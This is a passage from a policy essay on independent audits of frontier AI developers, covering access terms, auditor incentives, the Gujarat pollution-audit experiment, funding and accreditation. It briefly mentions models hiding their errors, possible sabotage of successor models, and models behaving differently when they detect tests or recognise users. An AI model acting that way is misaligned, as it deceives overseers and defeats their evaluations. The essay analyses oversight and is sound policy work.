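METR also wanted more than OpenAI has offered. In October it proposed that independent investigators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that its plan is narrower than METR's proposal. The magazine argues that an investigation can't be truly independent if the company being investigated has the final say on much of what investigators examine. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the argument doesn't depend on that dispute.

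OpenAI's best reply is that it did not have to admit anyone and is doing something with few precedents. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company is giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships. A short, narrow pilot lets the company find weaknesses in its own security arrangements before it gives outsiders wider access. The agreements also let assessors tell the public what they could not see.

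That is a good defence of starting small, but Altman had promised more. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz says the same of the whole programme, though he welcomes it and considers all four organisations good choices.

### Employees who speak to evaluators

Employees can tell an auditor which records to look for and which official explanations to doubt. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their own blind spots. She criticised OpenAI for giving none of the assessors access to its internal Slack messages, where they could see what employees discuss.

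Apollo can speak freely about confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Formal conversations must also go on record. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to talk to people not yet on the approved list.

Apollo also can't publish information from a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a training run rewarded a model for hiding its errors, Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest to this or look for proof in the training records. If OpenAI declined and the records were outside the agreed scope, Apollo could report only that OpenAI refused and how the refusal limits its conclusions.

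OpenAI has reasonable grounds for such a rule. An engineer may be mistaken or have incomplete information, and a formal statement commits the company to an answer that others can later check. But the rule also gives the company some control over evidence that could embarrass it. Asking for an attestation might also reveal the source, since OpenAI knows which employees it has approved and perhaps only a few of them would know about a particular training run.

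Employees may worry more about being identified since October, when OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Two of them link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators, but OpenAI denies the connection. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He later called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly retreat from.

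The public evidence doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed them. Even if the reasons had nothing to do with evaluators, other employees can't be sure of that, and some may decide it is safer not to volunteer for an interview. An auditor would struggle to detect this, because there would be no record of the employees who chose not to volunteer.

An agreement can make staff less afraid to speak to auditors. In its 2025 review, METR contacted volunteers at Anthropic privately, so the company did not have to know whom METR interviewed. Auditors could also combine what several people tell them before asking the company to confirm it, so that each source is harder to identify. The company could promise in writing not to punish anyone for speaking to an auditor in good faith, and let a board committee review any dismissal of an employee who had recently done so.

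## Paying and supervising auditors so that they report bad news

An auditor with good access and a firm right to publish may still hold back bad news if reporting it would cost the auditor money. In most audit markets, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it, so a strict auditor can lose the client to a more lenient one. Auditors can usually keep a client without lying, by accepting a doubtful explanation, describing a serious weakness mildly or stopping testing a little early.

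A simple calculation shows how strong this pressure can be. An auditor who thinks only about money gains by softening a report if

*q* × *V* > *d* × *P*

Here *q* is how much a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client, *V* is the value of the future work, *d* is the chance that someone discovers the softened report, and *P* is what that discovery would cost the auditor. Suppose a developer pays $1 million a year, the auditor expects five more years of work, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing that work by 40 percentage points. The auditor's expected loss from a harsh report is then $2 million. To make honesty more profitable, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million if the chance of discovery is 5%, or $4 million if it is 50%. Many auditors would report honestly anyway, but outsiders can't tell which ones.

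In CNBC's October report on AI evaluators (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, warns that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue could start "rubber-stamping stuff" unless the government oversees them. Fathom has an interest in that solution, since it promotes government-licensed evaluators and helped draft a federal bill that includes them, but the problem Freedman describes does occur in other industries.

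### Evaluators who take no fee

Some AI evaluators avoid the problem of fees by refusing them. METR accepts no payment for any of its risk assessments, including the Hugging Face investigation. It also turns down donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, as METR's *Why donate?* explains.

METR still depends on developers for free tokens, meaning free use of their models, and acknowledges that it uses a "significant" amount. METR can't pay salaries with them, but an investigation as large as the one into the Hugging Face attack depends on them.

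Access matters even more than payment. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments up to September 2026, and METR carried out 19 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. An American developer that stopped cooperating could therefore prevent much of METR's work on its models, even though it had never paid METR.

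This pressure is hard for outsiders to detect because, although a fee appears in a contract, nobody records an auditor's decision to drop a minor criticism in the hope of being invited back next year. METR has said openly that it needs good working relationships with developers, which at least warns readers that this pressure may affect its reports.

Since the autumn, developers have also come to depend more on their evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly committed to using outside evaluators, and few organisations have the necessary skills and reputation. A developer that dropped METR after a critical report would have trouble finding an equally credible replacement. That difficulty protects a well-known evaluator much better than a new one.

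An access agreement could protect both by running for several years and barring the developer from ending it because of a finding. American public companies have to disclose when they change financial auditors and whether they disagreed with the old one. If AI developers had to do the same when they ended an evaluator's access, they could not quietly replace a strict evaluator.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

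The most direct evidence on how to make auditors more truthful comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the plant's air and water emissions, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, audit teams already had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

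These safeguards achieved little. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

#### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old rules. They made four changes for the first group:

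1. **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot, so plants could not shop for a lenient one.
2. **Payment from a common pool.** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
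4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the researchers tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors there did not expect the checks, so the researchers could compare how truthful auditors were under the old and new rules.

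#### What happened to the reports

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles in the air. Back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

The table compares the two groups in the last season of the experiment. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit, and a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.

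| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| How far auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit | 28.8 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |
| Particle readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that back-checks put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| How far auditors understated pollution | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

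The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80% (23.4/28.8 ≈ 0.81) but didn't eliminate them. Even in the reformed system, auditors reported far more particle readings just under the limit than appeared in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. Across the two years, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the reformed system. A change in which firms did the work can't explain this difference, because the same firms reported more truthfully when the incentives changed.

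#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audit, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the reformed group. This is a meaningful reduction because emissions varied widely. For one common measure of water pollution, a standard deviation was nearly seven times the legal limit at plants that discharged without further treatment.

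The improvement came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern well. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports therefore gave the worst polluters much more to fear but made little difference to plants slightly over the limit.

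The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers had evidence that the high readings were genuine.

#### Which change mattered most

The researchers introduced the first three changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also doubted that some would work alone. With a common pool but no random assignment, plants could still have looked for a lenient auditor. Without back-checks, auditors might have taken the higher pay without reporting more accurately.

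When accuracy pay (the fourth change) began, the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests that accuracy pay had an effect, but the evidence is weaker than for the whole package. Accuracy pay was not randomly assigned on its own, so other changes at the same time could explain the rise.

The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually have started colluding with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but this leaves out some of the plants' costs of reducing pollution. The regulator was convinced enough to issue new guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment of auditors, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* from J-PAL,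 the research network to which the four economists belong.

### What carries over to AI

The experiment is good evidence that auditors respond to how they get work and whether anyone checks their work. AI auditors probably respond to similar incentives. Rotation and the threat of disqualification, which failed in Gujarat before the experiment, are obvious rules to write for AI auditing too, but they do little if nobody checks the reports.

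Copying the reform for AI audits would be harder. A back-check in Gujarat meant sending someone to the same chimney or drain with the same equipment. An inspector can repeat some AI tests almost as easily if the developer has kept the exact model version, tools and settings. The Hugging Face investigators could not rerun the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. An audit agreement should require the developer to preserve everything needed for a back-check until the deadline for back-checks has passed.

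Much of an AI audit can't be checked by repeating a measurement. If an auditor concludes that a model is very unlikely to sabotage its successors, no instrument can test whether that is right. Another team can review the same evidence, but a disagreement wouldn't prove that either team had been dishonest.

This also limits how much of an auditor's pay should depend on accuracy. An inspector could fairly reward an auditor whose test results others can reproduce. But if a large part of the fee depended on reproducible results, auditors would have a reason to spend their time on simple tests and neglect the harder question of what the results mean.

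Random checks are also less likely to catch an auditor who does few audits. In Gujarat, an auditor who falsified ten readings, each with a 20% chance of a back-check, had an 89% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). If an inspector reviewed a random 20% of AI audits, an auditor who did two a year would have only a 36% chance of being reviewed that year (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). With so few audits, the inspector should review every one and check a random sample of the evidence in each.

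Random assignment needs enough auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. AI has a handful of specialised auditing organisations, and a lottery could send a biology group to examine a cybersecurity claim. Changing auditors often would also waste time, because each new team has to learn how the developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings such as financial auditing. For AI, an outside body could choose among the qualified teams and appoint one for perhaps three years. The developer could object to a conflict of interest but couldn't choose the team.

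### Inspecting the auditors

Financial auditing is closer to AI auditing than pollution auditing is, because both involve a few very large clients and a lot of judgement. It also shows what can go wrong when the client pays. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron, an American energy company, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen approved Enron's accounts until shortly before the company collapsed in 2001, when it emerged that Enron had hidden large debts. Losing Enron as a client would have hurt the firm as a whole much less than the partners who depended on that account.

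Dependence on a big client explains less about the audit failure at Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020 after it emerged that 1.9 billion euros on its books probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, was a huge international firm that earned only a small share of its income from Wirecard. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself instead of asking a bank in Singapore directly about the money. An auditor of an AI developer makes the same mistake if it accepts the developer's summary of its incident logs without reading the logs.

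After Enron collapsed, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the auditors of public companies. It registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. Inspectors visit the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. They select some of a firm's audits, read its working papers and check whether the evidence supports its conclusions. Public companies help fund the board through a compulsory fee, so it doesn't have to compete for clients.

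Some foreign governments kept the board's inspectors out. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016)
compares auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not, all of whom had foreign clients listed in the United States. Those the board could inspect issued more warnings that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that admit inspectors may differ from the others in ways that also affect audits, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, but it is consistent with the results of the Gujarat back-checks.

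The United States did not change who pays auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, supported compulsory rotation of auditors, but that Congress did not adopt it. In every market the researchers knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, run as a non-profit. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Until such a body exists, they suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of how good the audits are. They also recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contract terms prevent developers from shopping for lenient auditors, and that people wait before moving between jobs at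 a developer and an auditor.

An inspector of AI audits could start with the auditor's raw test results and interview notes. The inspector should also compare the draft sent to the developer with the published version. If a finding became milder, the auditor should be able to point to the evidence that justified the change. The inspector would need access to the developer's confidential material, either by law or as a condition of every audit contract.

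Finding inspectors will be difficult because most people with the right skills already work for developers or evaluators. Gujarat avoided one conflict of interest by using engineering colleges, which were qualified to audit other kinds of plants but never competed to audit the ones in the experiment. Universities could lend staff to an AI inspector in the same way, as long as those staff did not want work from the auditor or the developer under review.

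### Who could pay

The table compares five ways to fund AI audits. Its assessments of their weaknesses draw on the evidence above and on how evaluators are currently funded.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Quick to arrange, and the company causing the cost bears it | The developer can reward leniency with more work | Anthropic pays Accenture |
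| A pool that all developers pay into | No single developer controls an auditor's income | Developers may influence whoever runs the pool | The compulsory fee behind the PCAOB, though it pays for inspections and not audits |
| Philanthropists | The auditor can investigate what no company wants to fund | Money may run out or follow donors' interests | METR |
| Insurers | They lose money if an audit misses a risk they have insured | They have little reason to examine risks they exclude | None among current AI audits described here |
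| Governments | Stable funding and possibly legal powers | Political pressure, and an interest in helping domestic companies | The UK AI Security Institute |

#### Money from developers

Anthropic uses the developer-pays model for its work with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, which will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. In a September blog post quoted by CNBC, Anthropic said it was funding this work directly because it was urgent and important. It acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and said the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

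Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business. But a team within a very large firm can still depend heavily on one client, as the Enron case suggests. Accenture could reduce that risk by having people outside the team approve its conclusions and decide its bonuses.

Evidence from credit ratings also supports having someone other than the assessed company pay the assessor. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger where the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

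#### A common pool

A common pool would be closest to the Gujarat reform, but in that experiment the researchers raised the money themselves, so the plants in the reformed system did not pay for their audits. The results therefore don't show how companies would react to a compulsory charge.

The charge would be small for frontier developers, since leading AI companies have each raised tens of billions of dollars. If six developers each needed a $1.5 million audit every year and the pool added 20% for inspections, the total would be $10.8 million a year.

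Contributions to the pool should be compulsory. If developers could leave, one that disliked a report could threaten to withdraw its money, and the others might follow to avoid paying more than their competitor. The body that runs the pool should also choose the auditors. If developers kept that choice, they could still favour lenient firms, even though the pool pays the auditors.

#### Donations and investment

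METR has shown that donations can support serious work. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. By comparison, its contributions in 2024 totaled $13.6 million, according to CNBC, which cited METR's most recent tax filing.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. In October 2024, for example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR's work from a group of philanthropic donors. That was more than METR's recorded contributions for the whole year, so METR presumably did not count all of it in 2024. Even so, $71 million would pay for more than six years of the imaginary pool above. METR also has to fund its research, but it had fewer than 50 full-time staff when CNBC reported on it, so money may no longer be its main constraint.

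Donors can have interests of their own. Some may own shares in AI companies, and others may give because they already think AI is dangerous. Having many donors reduces the influence of each one. METR's donors include The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

The UK AI Security Institute also funds METR. If METR reviews the institute's July incident, as the institute intends, it will be assessing one of its own funders. METR's policy is to disclose conflicts of interest it can't remove, so its report on the incident should state how much the institute contributes.

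For-profit evaluators are growing as well. Vals AI, which tests how well models perform tasks in particular industries, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Investors can help such a company get through its first years without depending on a single customer, but they will eventually want a return, which has to come from customers. Vals AI has a reason to be accurate if those customers are mainly banks or hospitals choosing a model, but it faces the same pressure as the auditors in Gujarat if they are mainly developers who want good scores to advertise.

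#### Combining the sources

Different kinds of work may need different funding. A compulsory pool suits routine audits, which every developer needs and whose cost is fairly predictable. Governments are best suited to fund tests that need classified knowledge. Donations are most useful for developing new methods and for investigations that neither companies nor governments want. An evaluator with all three sources could keep working if it lost one after an unwelcome report.

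Anthropic could produce some evidence on whether payment affects AI evaluators, because it now works with both Accenture, which it pays, and METR, a non-profit that refuses its money. It could ask them to assess the same safeguard separately, with the same access and time, and let both publish their conclusions. One comparison would prove little, since the two teams also differ in skill and outlook. But if paid evaluators were consistently milder over ten or twenty such comparisons, customers and regulators would have good reason to discount their reports.

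## Setting standards and finding enough qualified auditors

An auditor needs criteria to judge a developer against, but some developers may soon have auditors before those criteria are in place. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met American officials to discuss the White House accord they had signed in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired before the standards are set could help write them, and would then be checking its own work.

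Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but Brundage and colleagues had already found in January that nobody had produced generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI.

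### What auditors can use today

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems. ISO (2025) defines such a system as the connected parts of an organisation that set its AI policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the firms that certify organisations against 42001. It covers staff competence, conflicts of interest, how long an audit should take, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates.

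The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written AEF-1, a standard for the conditions of outside evaluations. It covers who the evaluator is, the scope of the work, and limits on access and publication. Auditors can also use a developer's own safety framework, the document in which the company states which risks it will test for and what it will do about them.

| Criteria | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
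|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The developer has processes for managing AI risks and follows them | Whether a particular model or safeguard can withstand an attack |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The certifier has suitable staff and procedures for 42001 audits | Whether its staff could test a frontier model |
| AEF-1 | The evaluator worked under acceptable conditions | Whether the tests were any good |
| The developer's safety framework | The company kept its own promises | Whether the promises were strong enough |

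A certified management system is evidence that a company will notice and record problems it knows how to look for, but it does not show that a model is secure. Suppose a developer requires staff to test whether each model will help with cyberattacks, record the result and get a manager's approval. An auditor samples the records and finds that staff followed every step. The company deserves its certificate, but its test may have consisted of 50 obvious requests, and a moderately clever attacker could still get past the safeguards.

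ISO treats product certification as a separate matter. A 42001 certificate can form part of a product certification scheme, but the scheme also needs criteria for the product itself, and frontier AI lacks such criteria.

One new service combines checks of processes with technical tests. Desai reports that the AICPA (the American accountants' professional body) and the company AIUC now offer a SOC 2 examination together with certification against AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, with new tests every quarter. This should be useful to businesses that buy agents, but a frontier audit also has to cover training and the models that a developer uses only internally.

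Brundage and colleagues note that existing laws generally require companies to have some kind of safety policy but contain few substantive standards. Some researchers have proposed that governments set a maximum level of risk in certain areas and let private organisations find efficient ways of staying below it. This would stop developers from setting their own standards, but it would require auditors to measure the risk, which is very difficult for rare failures.

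### How accreditation works

A customer who sees a certificate needs to know whether the firm that issued it is competent. Accreditation answers this through several layers of checks. For AI management systems, they work like this:

1. **Standards.** International committees write one set of requirements for developers and another for certifiers. Certifiers must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to all certification of management systems, and the additional AI requirements in 42006.
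2. **Assessment of the certifier.** A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, examines the firm's procedures and the competence of its staff.
3. **A defined scope.** The accreditation covers a particular kind of work. A firm accredited for 42001 certificates has not shown that it can test a model for biological risks.
4. **Assessment of the developer.** The accredited firm audits the developer, decides whether to issue a certificate, and returns for follow-up audits.
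5. **Withdrawal.** The firm can suspend, withdraw or narrow a developer's certificate. The accreditation body can do the same to the firm's accreditation.

In September 2025, UKAS was still only piloting accreditation for firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

No equivalent exists for frontier audits, so Brundage and colleagues propose one with several tiers. Individuals would first have to show basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then earn endorsements in specialties such as alignment, information security or biosecurity. An organisation could gain accreditation if it had enough qualified staff and good quality control. People without accreditation could still do limited technical tasks under an accredited team.

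Examiners could test candidates for the specialist endorsements by giving each one a model with a planted flaw and seeing whether the candidate finds it, since a written exam would be a poor test. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking auditors who already hold an endorsement by having a separate auditor repeat one of their audits with the same access.

The proposed oversight body, the "auditor of auditors", could revoke accreditation, impose fines or refer serious violations for enforcement. In a small field, revoking a firm's whole accreditation might leave several developers without an auditor, so the body might hesitate to do it. Suspending a single endorsement would be easier. If a firm failed an inspection of its biosecurity work, for example, it could continue its cybersecurity audits while another team rechecked its recent biosecurity findings.

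### Who should set the rules

#### An industry body

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms under government supervision. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, and industry would probably provide most of the funding.

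At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would update the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write its own secret tests so that developers could not train for them. It would work with government laboratories on national security, and outside auditors would help with the assessments.

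This plan is strong on testing models but much weaker on auditing companies. Thirty days might be enough for a limited audit of one model. A review before release would also miss models that a developer uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Former senior AI officials from the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology helped write the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which compares industry funding with banks paying for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's rules require public members of its board to outnumber industry representatives, but those members' interests can change over time. The article recommends that no industry money go towards defining "safe" and "tested", though developers could pay for shared testing tools.

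The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the project on 15 September. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were now going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that they had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

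The new body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would reportedly also certify outside auditors. Developers would then have a say in who may audit them, and no public authority could overrule them. The companies have not said what enforcement powers the body would have. Unless customers or governments refused to accept uncertified auditors, losing a certificate might have little effect on an auditor.

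#### Britain's plan

The UK government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods that auditors use, and accrediting audit firms. It chose to start with individuals because it thought the market was not mature enough for the other two. Certifying a method can take so long that AI auditors may need a different one by the time it is certified. A comparable scheme for cybersecurity products took six months to a year on average. Accrediting firms is difficult because their services vary widely and few suitable standards exist.

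The government asked a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills the work requires. Professional certification could follow, perhaps beginning with auditors. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that BCS, the chartered institute for IT, is leading the work on professional standards.

Britain's plan covers AI assurance in general, so a certified professional might be skilled at checking a bank's lending model for bias but know little about frontier models. The plan would need something like the specialist endorsements that Brundage and colleagues propose. Certifying an individual also can't show that their employer is independent.

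Of these plans, Brundage and colleagues' deals most directly with the quality of auditors, because its oversight body would inspect auditors and could punish them. But the plan needs legislation, which may take years. Until then, the industry body could develop technical tests, which need the developers' knowledge, and an organisation that takes no money from developers could decide who is qualified to audit them.

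### Private auditors or government testers

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because private organisations can pay more than governments and adapt faster. They want several governments to be able to appoint members of the oversight body's board, so no single country controls it. This matters because a government's priorities can change, and a country that relied only on a body focused on national security, like the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, might have nobody examining other harms.

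The case for government testing is strongest where the work depends on secrets, because an official laboratory can use classified knowledge of how a foreign intelligence service would attack or how someone would build a weapon. Few small evaluators could defend themselves against a state, and the Council on Foreign Relations article also warns that a body with early access to every developer's models would become a major target for spies.

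Governments can also compel a company to act. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. Governments may step in even if they are unprepared. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that fears about cyberattacks twice led American officials to improvise regulation that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

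The two approaches fit together fairly well. Government laboratories could run the classified tests, and private auditors could examine the rest of the company. Someone needs the power to stop a release, and it should be a public authority, because a private firm that could block a product worth billions would face enormous pressure from its client. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues in Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testing can't change companies' behaviour without further measures, such as a duty to fix the problems that testers find.

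### How many auditors the field needs

Six people worked on Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI for four months, which amounts to 24 person-months of full-time work. As an illustration, if five developers each had three audits of that size a year, the audits would take 360 person-months (24 × 3 × 5), or the work of 30 full-time experts.

That number is a minimum, because it is based on the assumptions that auditors spend all their working time on audits and that a team of six is big enough. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, tells Krywko that an audit team can't properly examine a development role without someone who has matching expertise. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the changes from the rows above.

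| Assumption | Person-months a year | Full-time experts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 audits a year by teams of six, each lasting four months | 360 | 30 |
| Each expert spends only eight months a year on audits | 360 | 45 |
| Teams have 12 people | 720 | 90 |
| A second team repeats one audit in five | 864 | 108 |

By comparison, METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff this autumn, and the whole specialised workforce is probably a few hundred people. If there are 300, staffing the first row would take a tenth of them, and staffing the last row would take more than a third. Many of them already have other work, such as developing new tests or advising ministers.

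The estimate also assumes that audits are spread evenly over the year, so that five teams of six are working at any time. If several developers prepared releases at the same time and ten of the 15 audits overlapped, the field would briefly need 60 people, even under the first row's assumptions.

Many more people do related work. The UK government estimates that 12,500 people work in AI assurance in Britain. If 1% of them could retrain for frontier audits, that would add 125 auditors, more than even the last row requires, but it is uncertain how many could. The government's research with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms mostly train auditors themselves, because available courses are expensive or of little practical use.

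### Growing quickly without lowering quality

When demand for auditors rises suddenly, the easiest way to meet it is to accept less qualified people as auditors. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more audits than the field can supply encourages auditors to cut corners. The accord's 31 December deadline creates this risk because a company can meet it by hiring almost anyone.

A safer way to add auditors is to train people on real audits. Suppose each team of six needs two people who have done a similar audit before. The five teams at work at any time would then need ten experienced auditors and 20 trainees. If half the trainees stayed in the field after a year, the number of experienced auditors would double to 20. Even at that rate, supply would grow far more slowly than demand could under a new law or accord.

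Brundage and colleagues consider academic researchers especially promising recruits, since many already have the technical skills and could use the extra income.

Fear of lawsuits could also limit the supply of auditors. A developer might sue an auditor whose honest report caused its share price to fall. Most auditors have far less money than the companies they examine, so they may turn down the riskiest systems, where outside scrutiny would be most valuable. Brundage and colleagues want narrow safe harbours for auditors who follow established practice, because broad protection could leave neither the developer nor the auditor responsible for harm.

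One useful measure of audit quality is how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. If agreement drops as new firms enter the market, the accreditation body should slow its approvals. Brundage and colleagues want public reports on the field's capacity and quality at least every quarter.

### Standards that fall behind the models

International standards take years to write, but developers release new models every few months. ISO published its requirements for AI management systems in 2023 and the matching requirements for certifiers in July 2025.

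An outdated standard can be worse than none if it directs auditors to the wrong evidence. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they recognised the person they were talking to, but that this isn't visible in newer ones. If a standard based on the older models required auditors to search the reasoning for signs of recognition, a newer model could pass while changing its behaviour for different users. Steinhardt says the field doesn't really know how to solve this problem.

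Developers may also learn to pass a fixed test without becoming safer. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a standard's goals permanent while allowing its methods to change. A standard could permanently require auditors to establish whether a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, while a technical committee updates the list of acceptable methods for checking this. Hassabis's quarterly updates and secret tests would work well for that list.

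Updating tests frequently makes results from different quarters hard to compare. Auditors could keep running some old tests alongside the new ones for a few releases, as long as the developer has not trained its models on the old tests.

Accreditation can also go out of date. An auditor who earned an endorsement by finding flaws in a 2025 model may not be able to find them in a 2027 model. Endorsements should therefore expire after perhaps a year, and auditors should have to find a planted flaw in a recent model to renew them.

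## Giving developers reasons to be audited

Qualified auditors will have little work unless developers have a reason to hire them. Saving staff time may not be enough of a reason for a developer with few large customers. A developer may also fear what an auditor will find. Lawmakers can require audits, and insurers, customers and courts can make it expensive to go without them.

Illinois is so far the only American state that requires frontier developers to hire independent auditors. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, it was the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and went further than both by adding a yearly audit.

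### Compulsory audits in Illinois

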